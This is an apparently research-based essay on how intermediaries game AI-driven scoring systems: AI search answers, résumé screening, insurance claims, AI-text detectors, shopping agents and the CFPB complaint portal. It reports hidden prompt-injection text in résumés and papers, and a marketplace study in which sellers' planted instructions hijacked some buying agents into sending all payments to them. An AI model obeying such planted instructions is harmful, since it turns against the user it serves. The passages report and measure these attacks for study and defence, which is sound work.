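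Martinez describes another method, GRADA, which reorders pages by how they relate to one another and reduces some attacks by up to about 80% with little loss of accuracy. GRADA might still treat ten blogs that praise the same hot tub as a consensus, depending on how it weighs agreement between pages. Martinez also warns that strict filters against promotion may penalize small publishers that describe their own products honestly, while lenient filters favor whoever can publish the most.

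### Is it a new service?

Sellers can reasonably argue that some of this work helps everyone. The SEO consultant Aleyda Solis complained that the Journal's investigation ignored the difference between brands that deserve to appear in an answer and brands that don't. If a chatbot gives a company's old prices or confuses it with another firm, correcting the sources is an improvement, like disputing an error in a credit report. 古廿, who is scathing about guaranteed rankings, thinks the part of GEO worth paying for is keeping a company's public information accurate and consistent.

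Critics reply that companies could already buy this under another name. Google's John Mueller warned in August 2025 that the harder someone pushes new acronyms, the more likely they are to be "making spam and scamming". The founder of Lorelight, which tracked brands in AI answers, closed it that October after finding that successful brands simply had good content, press coverage and strong reputations. Near Media's *EP 276- GEO Is CRO* (2026) similarly argues that firms chasing the sources AI engines cite today will lose to firms that build a reputation.

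The claim by Mueller and Lorelight is at least partly right, although Mueller works for an operator and Lorelight was a failed business. Google uses its ordinary ranking to find pages for AI answers, so ordinary SEO should help there. But a study that 古廿 cites found that nearly 30% of the domains in AI Overviews didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results. Other engines also select sources differently. Mapping those differences is a new service, but no one outside an engine can guarantee a place in its top three.

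Wen and colleagues want engines to label answers that rely on sources with a commercial interest. To avoid false alarms, the label would appear only when a cited page has a clear sign of that interest, such as an affiliate link or a sponsorship tag. Praise for a hot tub on another client's blog may have neither, so the label would mainly flag sellers who already disclose their interest.

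## Hiring screens, medical claims and shopping agents, 2023 to 2026

In search and AI answers, the party being scored is usually a business that wants more customers. Other AI systems now sort job applicants, review medical bills and check students' essays for signs of AI writing, and some have begun to buy things for their users. People try to game all of these systems, but some intermediaries can learn much more than others about the systems they target.

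### Résumés written for a machine reader

Estimates of how many employers screen applicants with AI vary. The Star (2025) cites a World Economic Forum figure that about 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank résumés. Resume Genius, which sells résumé help, surveyed hiring managers for its 2026 report and found that 58% used AI to screen applications, up from 35% a year earlier.

Résumé services are the intermediaries in hiring, but any chatbot can rewrite a résumé, and an applicant can run a small model on a laptop for free. To justify a fee, a service would have to offer information about employers' screening systems that an applicant can't get from a chatbot. That information is hard to get because applicants can't query those systems and employers seldom explain rejections.

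Better writing can still help applicants, but the benefit may not last once everyone has the same help. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) cites research by Wiles and colleagues, who found that software that helped applicants write their résumés improved the writing and increased hiring. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who found that widespread AI use made written applications less informative and that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often.

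Xu and colleagues tested whether language models prefer their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had several models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the résumé. A model then saw two summaries of the same person and picked the stronger. After an adjustment for text quality, the larger models chose their own summary over the human one by a margin of 67 to 82 percentage points. A margin of 82 points means choosing its own 91 times out of 100. The three models checked against human judges favored their own summaries even when the judges preferred the human version.

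In a simulation of 24 occupations, candidates whose summaries were written by the model doing the screening were 23% to 60% more likely to win one of four interview slots. But each candidate competed against a copy with the same qualifications, which gives wording more influence than it would have among candidates whose qualifications differ. Two simple fixes, telling the model to ignore who wrote the text and adding votes from smaller models, reduced the model's preference for its own summaries by 17% to 63%.

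This suggests that an intermediary could find out which model an employer uses and sell applications written with it. The advantage is less reliable when other applicants also use AI. For instance, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write 5,500 cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates for each job, and had nine of the models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.45 points above the norm for the same candidate. Those by Llama 3.1 8B, one of two small models that can run on a laptop, averaged 0.53 points below. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the top model's advantage fell to 0.12 points, about a twentieth of the roughly 2.25-point difference between strong and moderate candidates' CVs.

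Small differences matter near a cutoff. In the worst pairing, where strong candidates used a poorly rated writer and weaker candidates used a well rated one, about 2 of 25 strong candidates lost their places. Testing letters without CVs would also have misled a service into recommending GPT-4o mini to clients. Its letters ranked second when evaluators saw nothing else, but scored slightly below average when evaluators also saw the CV. GEO experiments similarly overstated their gains by skipping the search step.

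### Text that only the software sees

Some job applicants hide text in their résumés that software will read but people won't see. Fortune (2024) describes the trick as years old. It quotes an executive at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, whose untested guess was that the trick might account for 10% or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés.

Estimates of how common it is to hide text in résumés range from 1% to 41%. In a survey by Greenhouse, a hiring platform, 41% of US job seekers admitted to it, according to Fortune (2025). ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, or around 100,000 a year. Its head of AI told The Independent that the share of all résumés was probably in single digits, and Greenhouse put the share of applications on its platform at 1%. Both Greenhouse figures could be right, because if 41% of job seekers each hid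 text in one application out of 40, about 1% of applications would contain it. Some respondents may also have interpreted the survey question loosely.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. Their detector looked for text that a person couldn't see, then used a language model to judge whether it was meant to manipulate the screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. They estimate that 14% of such flags are false alarms, often caused by decorative text or templates. They also checked 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared and found nothing hidden, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of cleared résumés, so the detector could have missed more cases than it found.

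Some résumés contained hidden text before employers commonly used language models. In the longer of the two datasets, the share of résumés with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers became aware of the practice. More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instructions to the AI. Most of the hidden text listed skills, which suggests that applicants were targeting keyword matching.

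None of the hidden text appeared to have been tuned by computer to a particular model. This is what one would expect if applicants were following general tips, and it is some evidence that no intermediary had worked out how the screening systems behaved. HireEZ responded by building the detector into its product, and checking a résumé costs about a hundredth of a cent.

Employers complain about more than hidden text. In Greenhouse's survey, 65% of US hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively, which included reading from AI-generated scripts and appearing as deepfakes. Georgia CEO's *Nearly Two-Thirds of Managers Say AI-Generated Resumes are Making Hiring Harder* (2026) reports a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half in which 65% of managers said AI-written résumés made hiring harder. Robert Half sells recruiting services, so it benefits when employers find hiring difficult.

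### Hospitals, insurers and patients

In US health care, the operator is an insurer that decides whether to approve a treatment in advance (prior authorization) and whether to pay the bill afterwards. The scored party may be a hospital, a doctor or a patient. Hospitals turn patient records into billing codes, which determine the payment. For example, a hospital stay falls into a diagnosis-related group with its own price, and recording an additional illness can move the stay into a more expensive group.

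Software vendors serve as intermediaries by automating the paperwork for medical claims. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes AI tools that summarize patients' visits and help with coding and billing. Insurers also use AI. In a survey that KFF cites, 84% of 93 insurance companies in 16 states used AI or machine learning for some purpose. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that 37% of large health insurers in a 2024 survey used AI for prior authorization and 44% used it to process claims.

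Most insurance denials go unchallenged. In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US program for older people, decided nearly 50 million prior authorization requests and denied 6.4% of them in full or in part. Patients and providers appealed 11.7% of those denials and won at least a partial reversal in about 82% of the appeals, according to data the insurers reported to the government.

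Firms have begun to sell appeals to patients. Claimable charges $50 to draft an appeal with AI and send it to the insurer, according to Awesome Capital's *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026), a blog post. Sheer Health's app reads a patient's bills and answers questions about what the insurance covers, according to POZ. People who appeal today probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so an 82% success rate wouldn't last if everyone appealed. But if an appeal over a $1,000 bill succeeds even one time in ten, it is worth $100 on average, twice Claimable's fee. Much of what these firms sell is real improvement, because a successful appeal often corrects a mistake.

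Gaming and improvement are harder to tell apart in hospital coding. Two large insurers, Centene and Elevance Health, have accused providers of using AI for "aggressive coding," according to Becker's *Where payers stand in the ‘AI arms race’ with providers*. The American Hospital Association (AHA) says the claim that AI has raised costs in this way is unsubstantiated. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to other causes of higher coding, including an aging population, and to hospitals' legal duty to code correctly.

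The consulting firm Oliver Wyman takes a view between the two. Its *Payers, Providers Can Curb The AI Arms Race In Revenue Cycle* reports that insurers see more hospital stays in high-paying billing groups and recover less from reviewing claims, and attributes both to better documentation and coding. A hospital that starts recording a patient's kidney disease, which it used to leave out, is paid more for an accurate bill. A rise in coded illness alone therefore can't settle the argument about spending. Measuring gaming would require comparing the codes with patients' actual conditions at hospitals with and without the software.

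Each side also blames the other for starting the escalation. A revenue officer at UNC Health, a hospital system, told HealthLeaders that insurers had probably adopted AI a little earlier and that providers were "just catching up". Hospital executives give a similar account in Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘AI arms race’ reshaping healthcare* and complain of mounting denials. Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana, alleging that algorithms denied care without human oversight, according to Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025). The insurers say they are responding to inflated bills.

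The hospitals' account of who bought AI first is plausible, but it doesn't show who started the dispute, since hospitals and insurers argued over codes and denials by hand before either had AI. Some denials also have causes other than an insurer's algorithm. *AI Cannot Fix a Broken Claims Paradigm* (2026) discusses an article that attributed rising denials partly to bad data, short staffing and outdated technology.

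Some insurers have responded by downcoding, which means paying for a less serious condition than the hospital billed. The AHA objects that many of these insurers describe their members as sicker when their own payments depend on it. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers more when their members' records show more illness. These insurers therefore have a reason to want fewer diagnoses when they are the operator reviewing a hospital's bill, and more when they are the scored party and the government is calculating their payment.

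### Tools that disguise AI-written text

Colleges have used software to detect AI-written essays since 2023, and companies now offer tools, known as humanizers, that alter text to look less like AI writing. Some are free and others cost about $20 a month, according to NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI*. Some users want to hide cheating, while others say they wrote their essays themselves and are afraid that a detector will flag their work as AI-written.

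The fear is reasonable. Turnitin, which sells one of the most widely used detectors, acknowledged in 2023 that its tool wrongly flagged 4% of human-written sentences, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) covers a Stanford study that found detectors biased against non-native English speakers. *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating* (Davalos and Yin, 2024) reports that about two-thirds of teachers regularly use such tools, so even tiny error rates can affect many students. If a college checks 50,000 honest essays a year and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, 500 essays come under suspicion.

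An honest student who pays $20 a month spends $180 over a nine-month academic year to avoid that risk. The student is in the same position as the qualified applicants who had to buy tutoring once the college raised its threshold. The protection may also be poor. Tech & Learning's *AI Humanizers* reports that detectors still flagged most humanized text. One tool left a score of 100% AI-written unchanged, and another lowered it to 66%.

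Turnitin has responded with a tool against AI paraphrasing in July 2024, a controlled writing environment in May 2025, and a feature that looks for signs of humanizers in August 2025, according to Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025). Turnitin called the easy availability of humanizers "a growing threat to academic integrity" in its announcement, quoted in THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025).

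The August feature could make things worse for honest students, because an essay they ran through a humanizer for protection may now look like an attempt to hide cheating. The controlled writing environment instead gives the teacher evidence of how the student wrote the essay, which is harder to fake than the style of the finished text and closer to what the teacher wants to know.

Academic publishing has had a smaller version of the problem. Zhang and colleagues mention that in 2025 some authors used instructions aimed at AI to manipulate the peer review of their papers. Any author who suspects that a reviewer uses a chatbot can do this without an intermediary.

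### What a seller can change for an AI shopper

An AI shopping agent looks at several products and chooses one for its user. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out what influences the choice. They randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels of eight products shown in two rows of four. The table shows how three changes affect a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

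| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

For GPT-4.1, an additional 0.1 stars offset a 67% higher price, which gives sellers a strong incentive to buy fake reviews. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to one of the best places in the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. All three models chose products in the top row more often, but the best column varied by model, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

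In the same study, a second model acted for a seller. It saw the competitors' market shares and rewrote one product's description without inventing features. The rewrites raised that product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a quarter produced gains of 9 to 24 points. An intermediary that ran many tests could keep only the rewrites that worked.

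*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures how much money a change to a product's description is worth to a seller, rather than only how much it raises the chance of selection. The researchers offered models two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If the model still chooses the product half the time when it costs 13% more, the sentence is worth 13% of the original price. The table shows results for headphones.

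| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it a popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For GPT-4o, the best-seller sentence was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. Claude Sonnet's figures were low, but the sentences still affected its choices. It usually preferred the recommended product at equal prices, but switched as soon as that product cost slightly more. The same claim about audio experts had almost no effect on GPT-4o when the product was a coffee machine, so relevance did affect the model's choices.

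The researchers stipulated that all the sentences were true, so the agent had some reason to consider them. A shopper who pays 13% more for a product that 10,000 people bought may be getting useful information about it, but pays the extra for nothing if the seller made up the number, and the models had no way to check. Buecheler and colleagues used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, and small changes in the instructions moved some results by several points, so the rankings are more reliable than the exact percentages.

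Agents that negotiate can be manipulated in other ways. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some AI agents bought meals or building work from others. Some sellers used fake credentials, invented reviews or instructions meant to take over the buying agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but the instructions often made GPT-4o and two small open models send all their payments to the manipulative seller.

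But every model tended to accept the first offer it received. They accepted first offers 60% to 100% of the time and third offers hardly ever, an advantage of 10 to 30 times in most cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the worst, accepting the first offer every time in some tests. A seller facing such an agent gains more from replying faster than from offering a better meal or a lower price. Buyers' total benefit also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

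AI agents also choose software tools, such as a weather service, from public directories where each provider writes its own listing. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), the agents gave checkable facts no more weight than praise, and a warning in their instructions changed the behavior of only one of five models. When the listings were identical, the share for the tool listed first was about 72 percentage points higher, though Claude favored the one listed second. The paper concludes that the directories should fix the problem by randomizing the order and hiding sales text from the agent. A directory can do both without knowing which model the agent runs on.

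Most of the models in the shopping experiments now have successors, and a seller can't assume the results apply to the newer models. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and market shares shifted substantially.

### What agents can buy now

On November 13, 2026, OpenAI gave its personal agents, called Dots, a way to pay. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet lets an agent pay by card without seeing the card details, and it launched first for US subscribers to the Pro plan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, but its plans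 have changed before. According to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), OpenAI launched a feature called Instant Checkout in fall 2025 and soon backed away from it. Meta says more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, its rival personal agent, by late October.

Requiring the user's approval protects them from purchases they didn't want, but does less about a biased choice. The user sees the headphones the agent picked and their price, but might not notice that an almost identical pair costs $17 less. Some retailers have banned AI agents, which stops agents from buying there but doesn't improve their choices elsewhere.

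A market for influencing these purchases has barely formed. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026) observes that GEO vendors' tools don't track individual products, only brands, and can't show which change caused a result. It proposes a system for sellers that would track products. OpenAI has released guidance for businesses whose customers use agents. No intermediary seems to have an established business raising a particular product's chances with Dots or Muse, probably because agents still make few purchases compared with people.

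### Why some cases have stronger intermediaries

| | Hiring | Medical claims | AI-text detection | Shopping agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At stake for the scored party | A job | Payment or treatment | A grade or a place at college | A sale |
| Speed of feedback | Weeks, if any | Sometimes seconds | Minutes with a public detector | Seconds in a test |
| Possible clients | Millions, each for a short time | Thousands of hospitals, plus patients | Millions of students | Sellers of almost anything |
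| Cost of probing | High | Low for large providers | Low with a public detector | Very low in a test |
| Paid intermediary | Résumé services | Coding vendors and appeal writers | Humanizers | None established for single products |

Hiring and medical claims both involve high stakes, but hospitals can learn much faster than job applicants. If a new résumé raised an applicant's chance of an interview from 5% to 10%, the applicant would have to send about 430 applications with each version to detect the difference reliably. A résumé service could pool its clients' results, but clients would have to report their rejections, and the results would come from many different screening systems.

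A hospital group that files a million claims a year could detect a drop in its denial rate from 10% to 9% with about 27,000 claims, or ten days of filing. Its ordinary claims serve as probes at no additional cost. Initial denials now sometimes arrive within seconds of submission, according to HFMA's *Battle of the Bots intensifies over denials* (2026). A group that large may not need an intermediary to pool data for it, but a small clinic or a single patient does, so vendors and appeal writers have more to offer them.

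Detectors and shopping agents are cheap to test for a different reason: outsiders can query many of the same systems themselves. Buecheler and colleagues used 1,152 trials to price one sentence with one model, which would cost about $2.30 at an assumed fifth of a cent per trial. A single seller could afford this, but would have to repeat it for every model, product and update, which again favors an agency with many clients. The tests would still miss any information a personal agent has about its user, which neither a seller nor an agency can query.

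## Flooded complaints and what an overseer can still see, 2019 to 2026

The overseer of a scoring system, either its operator or a regulator, uses signals such as complaints, clicks and usage logs to judge how the system is working. Intermediaries add to those signals whenever they probe a system or file a dispute, and their activity may eventually make up most of what the overseer sees. The best-documented case is the complaint portal of the CFPB, the regulator that sued Lexington Law. In June 2026 the agency announced that it could not rely on the portal's data as a picture of the market.

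### Five million complaints about credit reports

A consumer describes a problem in the portal's online form, the CFPB forwards the complaint to the company, and the company normally has 15 days to answer. Credit bureaus generally treat a complaint about an error as a dispute, so it triggers the same kind of check as a letter under the 1970 law, except that a federal agency records the result. That gives credit repair firms a good reason to use the portal too.

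The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals for all financial products:

| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Credit reporting accounts for most of the growth. The CFPB counted more than 150,000 credit reporting complaints in 2019 and about 5.8 million in 2025. Far fewer than five million people sent the 2025 complaints, because one form can produce complaints about up to four companies. The three national bureaus were the subject of 5.1 million of those complaints, and 1.7 million forms would have been enough to produce that many if each form had named all three.

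The CFPB blames the rise in complaints on credit repair firms that use the portal as a business tool, influencers who urge their followers to complain, AI tools that act for consumers, and new businesses that dispute accurate entries to raise scores. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the agency's view that language models and AI agents let bad actors flood the system with "duplicative and spurious" complaints.

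Companies can return a complaint to the CFPB if they think it is improper. In 2025 they returned about 470,000 because they suspected fraud and 63,000 because an unauthorized third party seemed to be involved. These returns made up only 9% of the complaints the agency forwarded. One credit bureau, which the CFPB doesn't name, made more than 90% of the fraud returns. The other two probably received many of the same complaints and did not return them, so the count reflects one company's policy more than the amount of fraud.

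### Copied complaints

In February 2024, an identity theft complaint from Texas began with the words "In the quiet humdrum of everyday life". Over the next 309 days, 5,097 more complaints from 32 states repeated its story word for word. The example comes from *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, an August 2026 Frank on Fraud blog post with the most detailed public analysis of the flood of complaints.

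For the blog, Anthropic's model Claude Fable analyzed the 17.1 million complaints that the CFPB had made public by late July 2026. About 3.8 million included a narrative, the consumer's own account, which the agency published only if the consumer agreed. The model converted the narratives to lower case, removed extra spaces and computed a hash of each one, a short code that is the same for identical texts. To find near copies, it used minhash, which estimates how much two texts overlap without comparing them in full, and then checked the likely pairs for at least 82% similarity.

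About 1.7 million narratives exactly matched at least one other. The share of narratives with an exact match rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 59.3% in 2025. The most common template, a privacy notice citing the Fair Credit Reporting Act, appeared 93,287 times, and 30,110 of the copies contained the same grammatical mistake. Sellers on Gumroad and Etsy included the template in packages that cost $5 to $15.

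The 59.3% probably overstates the use of templates. Someone who writes one honest account and uses it to complain about all three bureaus creates three matching complaints, and the post describes no correction for this. A more reliable figure is 23%, the share of all narratives that came from 204 templates appearing at least 1,000 times each. Even if every sender had complained about all three bureaus, each of those templates would have had more than 300 senders.

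A copied text can still describe a real problem. A victim of identity theft who doesn't know the law might sensibly pay $5 for wording that cites it. The blog is written for people who work in fraud prevention, whose services are worth more when fraud is common. Its author calls the senders "credit washers" without checking any of their credit files.

The post also reports that companies granted non-monetary relief, usually a change to a credit report, in 45.8% of template complaints and 20.6% of complaints in general. Most of the gap may come from the subject of the complaints. Templates mainly concern credit reports, and companies gave such relief in 40% of all credit reporting complaints in 2025, compared with 5% of those about bank accounts. A fair test would compare template complaints with other complaints about the same bureau in the same month.

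AI-written text is an even poorer sign of abuse. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 15.3% of complaint text by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. Applying the 17.7% to all of 2024 gives about 560,000 complaints, but the total rose by 1.5 million that year. So even if nobody would have filed those complaints without AI, they would explain little more than a third of the rise. However, newer AI text may escape detection, and the study ends before complaints doubled again in 2025.

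AI also seems to help people who need it. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analyzed 1,134,512 complaints from 2015 to 2024 and estimated that using a language model raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. They also found that people who would otherwise have done worse were more likely to use one. A filter that rejected AI-written complaints would therefore harm these people most.

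### Real errors and weaker enforcement

The National Consumer Law Center disputes the CFPB's explanation, arguing that the volume of complaints reflects widespread errors and people's frustration with how bureaus handle disputes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The FTC's 2012 study and the bureaus' older figures suggest that 26% of some 210 million people, or about 55 million, have a potentially important error. Even if all 5.8 million complaints were genuine, most of the errors would still be unreported.

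But errors can't have become nearly 40 times as common since 2019. The group's argument works only if many people who used to put up with errors now complain, perhaps because complaining has become easier. Easier reporting has had this effect elsewhere. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) mentions a Boston app for requesting city services that raised the number of reports by 33%. The researchers also collected 84 recent surges in demand for government services, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable observers had attributed to AI. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith. The researchers make no claim about how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT.

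Other suggested causes explain less of the increase. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* cites experts who pointed in 2025 to payment scams and news coverage of the agency's troubles. Complaints about money transfers rose steeply but made up less than 2% of the 2025 total.

Weaker enforcement helps explain why Experian and TransUnion resolved a smaller share of complaints in consumers' favor in 2025, though it came too late to explain the growth up to 2024. The Trump administration took control of the CFPB in February 2025, froze its investigations and dropped enforcement actions, including one against TransUnion. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of its complaints in the consumer's favor in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate fell by about half between the summer and October of 2025.

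Equifax's rate didn't fall similarly. Days before the change of administration, it had agreed under a binding order to pay $15 million and reform how it handles disputes. All three bureaus faced the flood, so if spurious complaints alone had pushed relief down, Equifax's rate should have dropped too. The comparison covers only three companies, and the order didn't specifically mention complaints from the portal. TransUnion attributes its decline to a new process that sends poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel, and Experian says it investigates all legitimate complaints.

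These differences make relief a poor measure of how many complaints are genuine. The three bureaus reported granting non-monetary relief in 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024, and hardly any of that relief can have come from Experian. The CFPB also found that companies used the non-monetary relief category in different ways.

### Changes to the portal in 2026

The first changes went live on February 4, a week after the bureaus' trade association sent the CFPB a letter. Users had to click through three pages of notices. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) quotes the first, which told users in capital letters that they must dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining. They also had to attest that their complaint was true. Another notice told them to wait 45 days after a dispute, according to National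 Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*.

Consumer groups replied in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026) that the law creating the agency contains no such requirement. They also objected that the notices appeared before every kind of complaint, including mortgage complaints. In 88% of the credit reporting complaints that companies answered in 2025, consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company. Companies report different rates, and the CFPB had earlier said companies couldn't reliably verify prior disputes.

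On June 24 the agency announced a larger overhaul. People who create an account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and third parties must disclose their involvement. The CFPB also plans to check postal addresses, and is considering whether to let bureaus return a complaint if the consumer hasn't disputed the error with them first. The agency offered no evidence of widespread abuse and no test for telling abuse from a legitimate complaint, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*.

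The same announcement redefined the agency's backlog to include only complaints that have waited more than 30 days, so later backlog figures will look better than earlier ones even if the agency handles complaints no faster.

On August 14 the CFPB stopped publishing narratives. It argued that they were unverified, told one side of the story and needlessly harmed companies' reputations. Pluta (2026) replies in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* that the agency published a narrative only after the company confirmed the person was its customer, and that companies could publish a response beside it. His point about identity is sound, but confirming that someone is a customer does not confirm that their story is true.

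The agency still collects narratives and shares complaints with other regulators. It moved the old narratives to an online reading room, but outsiders can't see new ones. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes repeatedly using the narratives as a reporter to spot larger problems. The analysis of copied complaints, which is the best public support for the CFPB's own case, also depended on them. Nobody outside government will be able to repeat that analysis on new complaints to see whether the June changes reduced copying. A drop in total complaints won't show that they did, because the changes could also discourage people with real errors from complaining.

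### Why a good filter may not be enough

The table shows what would happen if the CFPB ran five million complaints through a filter that caught 90% of spurious complaints and wrongly rejected 10% of genuine ones. Both rates are assumptions. The table uses two guesses at how many complaints are genuine. The low guess is the 2019 volume, assuming the number of people with real complaints hasn't changed. The high guess counts every complaint that led to non-monetary relief.

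| | 150,000 genuine | 2.1 million genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine share before the filter | 3% | 42% |
| Genuine complaints that pass | 135,000 | 1,890,000 |
| Spurious complaints that pass | 485,000 | 290,000 |
| Genuine share after the filter | 22% | 87% |
| Genuine complaints rejected | 15,000 | 210,000 |
| Spurious complaints removed per genuine one rejected | 291 | 12 |

In the first case the filter removes most of the work, but nearly four-fifths of the regulator's remaining data are still spurious. In the second the remaining data are fairly clean, but the filter turns away 210,000 people with real problems. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much harm is done by rejecting a genuine complaint. If it does as much harm as processing 50 spurious ones, the filter is a clear gain in the first case and a clear loss in the second.

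The CFPB could calculate the genuine share from the number of complaints that pass if it knew the filter's error rates. With the assumed rates, 12.4% of complaints pass in the first case and 43.6% in the second. But a filter that caught 87.6% of spurious complaints would also pass 12.4% if no complaint were genuine. To learn the error rates, someone has to investigate a sample of complaints and find out which were true.

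Real filters make the mistakes assumed in the table. Both the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and rejected legitimate complaints. ProPublica describes a Colorado accountant, Rebecca Sheppard, whose credit report showed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She sent TransUnion a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it didn't believe the request had come from her.

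Careful investigation is also expensive. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to handle disputes covering 38 million items, or nearly 900 items per worker per working day. The company has since added staff, though it won't say how many.

### The same problem for an AI developer

AI developers also learn about their systems from users, and intermediaries can distort what they learn in at least four ways. The evidence ranges from direct measurement to guesswork, partly because only the developers can see their logs.

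The first is test traffic, the questions that GEO vendors repeatedly send to live engines. The share of a developer's usage log made up of these questions is unknown, so the harm to the logs is an inference. The share is probably tiny across a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it could be large for a narrow topic. Suppose that 20 people a day ask an engine for the best hot tub for sciatica, and that ten manufacturers each pay a vendor to ask the question in five wordings, eight times a day. The vendors would then send 400 of the 420 daily questions, and a developer using the log to learn what people with sciatica want would mostly be reading the vendors' tests.

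Developers can exclude tests that come from a known vendor's account, but a tool that imitates an ordinary user is harder to recognize. The problem may also affect auditors. Wen and colleagues suggest choosing audit questions from public data on popular searches, such as Google Trends, and that data may include vendors' searches.

Optimized text is the best-established route. Researchers have measured its effect on retrieval, both with invented brands and with live engines that cited companies' own rankings, but its effect on training data is still inferred. Liang and colleagues estimate that AI had written or modified about 24% of the text in press releases on the service Newswire by late 2023. That shows how much AI-assisted promotion was already on the web, but not that companies wrote it to influence models or that any developer trained on it. A false claim that gets into training data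 will be harder to remove than one in a search index. A search company can drop a page from its index in a day, while a model may keep repeating the claim until its developer retrains or replaces it.

Sellers could also manipulate feedback. The CFPB's portal offers indirect evidence, since Shin and colleagues found that how a complaint was written affected the company's response. No public study appears to have measured sellers gaming the ratings or error reports that people send to AI developers, but a few fake ratings might be enough. If one in a hundred of those 20 daily hot tub questions led to a rating, the developer would get about six a month, and an agency could outnumber them by submitting seven. A developer that acts on ratings for a single topic is therefore at more risk than one that uses only broad averages.

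The fourth distortion hides who the user is. One measure of this is the 63,000 complaints that companies returned because they noticed or suspected an unauthorized third party, a count that leaves out any cases they missed. Lexington Law sent its letters in its clients' names. Schmitz and colleagues point out that officials can often recognize AI-written text, but an agent filling in a structured form may look exactly like a person.

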